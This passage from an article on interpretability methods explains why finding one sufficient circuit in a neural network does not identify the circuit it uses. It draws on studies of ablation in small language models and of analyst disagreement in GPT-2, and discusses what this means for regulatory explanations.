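Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. The procedure used by He and colleagues needed between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum in most of their tests on recurrent networks and small language models. The usual practice of testing each set on a batch of examples and accepting the measured success rates is riskier. When the best set in a language model was half a percentage point below the threshold, a batch of 100 examples led 38% of the time to the false claim that a set had reached it, and a batch of 2,000 did so 16% of the time.

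The wording of a claim also affects how much work it takes to prove. Researchers can show that some set of three units is enough by finding one such set, but to show that no smaller set is enough, they have to rule out every smaller set. A network with six hidden units has just 21 of these, 6 single units and 15 pairs. In the larger language models that He and colleagues tested, ruling out every pair of attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier words, took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. This is a good practical reason to study small networks.

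Further trials won't help to choose among the 85 circuits for XOR, because each is enough to compute the function and the trials will keep confirming all 85. Finding one of them therefore doesn't justify calling it *the* circuit that the network uses.

### What removing a part can show

Researchers often make such claims after they remove or overwrite a group of units and the network's answer changes. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined such groups in small pretrained language models answering two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz copied in the activity of 12 units from the simpler question of which country the tower is in, and in most cases the model's preferred answer changed from the final answer, Paris, to the intermediate one, France.

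Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no units in common could each change it on their own in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. A researcher who found only one of these subsets could easily have reported it as the place where the model stores the country.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how removing units can give misleading evidence about what they represent. Setting 12 selected units to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital by 27%, while doing the same to random units had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 units' values with values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. Their activity hardly varied from question to question, so it could not have carried much information about any particular city. The model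 seems to have needed a steady signal from them.

Researchers can find out how often their methods mislead them by applying them to a system they already understand. Jonas and Kording proposed using a microprocessor in 2017. Suppose an analyst removes one transistor and finds that a single program stops while the others keep running. The analyst might conclude that the transistor is responsible for that program. The chip's design could show that it belongs to a general-purpose adding circuit, and that only this program happened to need the missing transistor. Brains have no such design to consult, and neither do trained networks, which is why McCoy and colleagues tested their method on two encoders they had built themselves.

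### Explanations offered as assurance

Having several explanations that fit the same system causes practical problems when people rely on one of them to decide whether the system is acceptable. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Mahale (2026) asked in *Explanation Multiplicity* whether two competent analysts who examined the same system with the same tool would file compatible statements.

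Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that handles sentences ending with one person giving something to another. Such a search requires several choices, including how to disable a component and how to measure the effect. Mahale varied seven of these choices, using only options from published implementations, and ran 15,840 combinations. A circuit met the selection rule in 7,561 of them. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

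Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, a large circuit mainly in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the combinations. The next most common, a small circuit mainly in the late layers, came from 28.5%. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most about 4% of their connections. Mahale proposes that a statement should be filed only if a large majority of reasonable analyses agree on it. The most lenient threshold, 80%, is almost twice the 41.1% observed.

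Agreeing on some of the choices in advance would help, but not enough. The measure of damage was the most influential choice, but even when every analyst used the same one, the statements differed 59.4% of the time. When the statements left out size and Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27.1% of the time. Statements about random circuits of the same sizes differed 38.2% of the time, so the search did find something about the model, but not enough for two analysts to be confident of agreeing on which layers perform the computation.

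The study covers one model and one task, and it gives every combination of settings equal weight. More than half of the circuits that met the selection rule came from a single measure of damage. Analysts would probably favour a few popular settings and agree more often than these figures suggest. But some of that agreement would come from their shared habits, and a regulator could mistake it for evidence about the system.

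A proof that a network is at least 95% accurate, like those for group multiplication, remains valid however many other explanations fit the network. So does the claim that some set of two units is enough to carry the parity of a string. But the claim that a system will handle new combinations correctly because it combines symbols by rule depends on the symbolic description holding beyond the cases already tested. Another explanation that fits those cases equally well may imply that the system will fail on the new ones.
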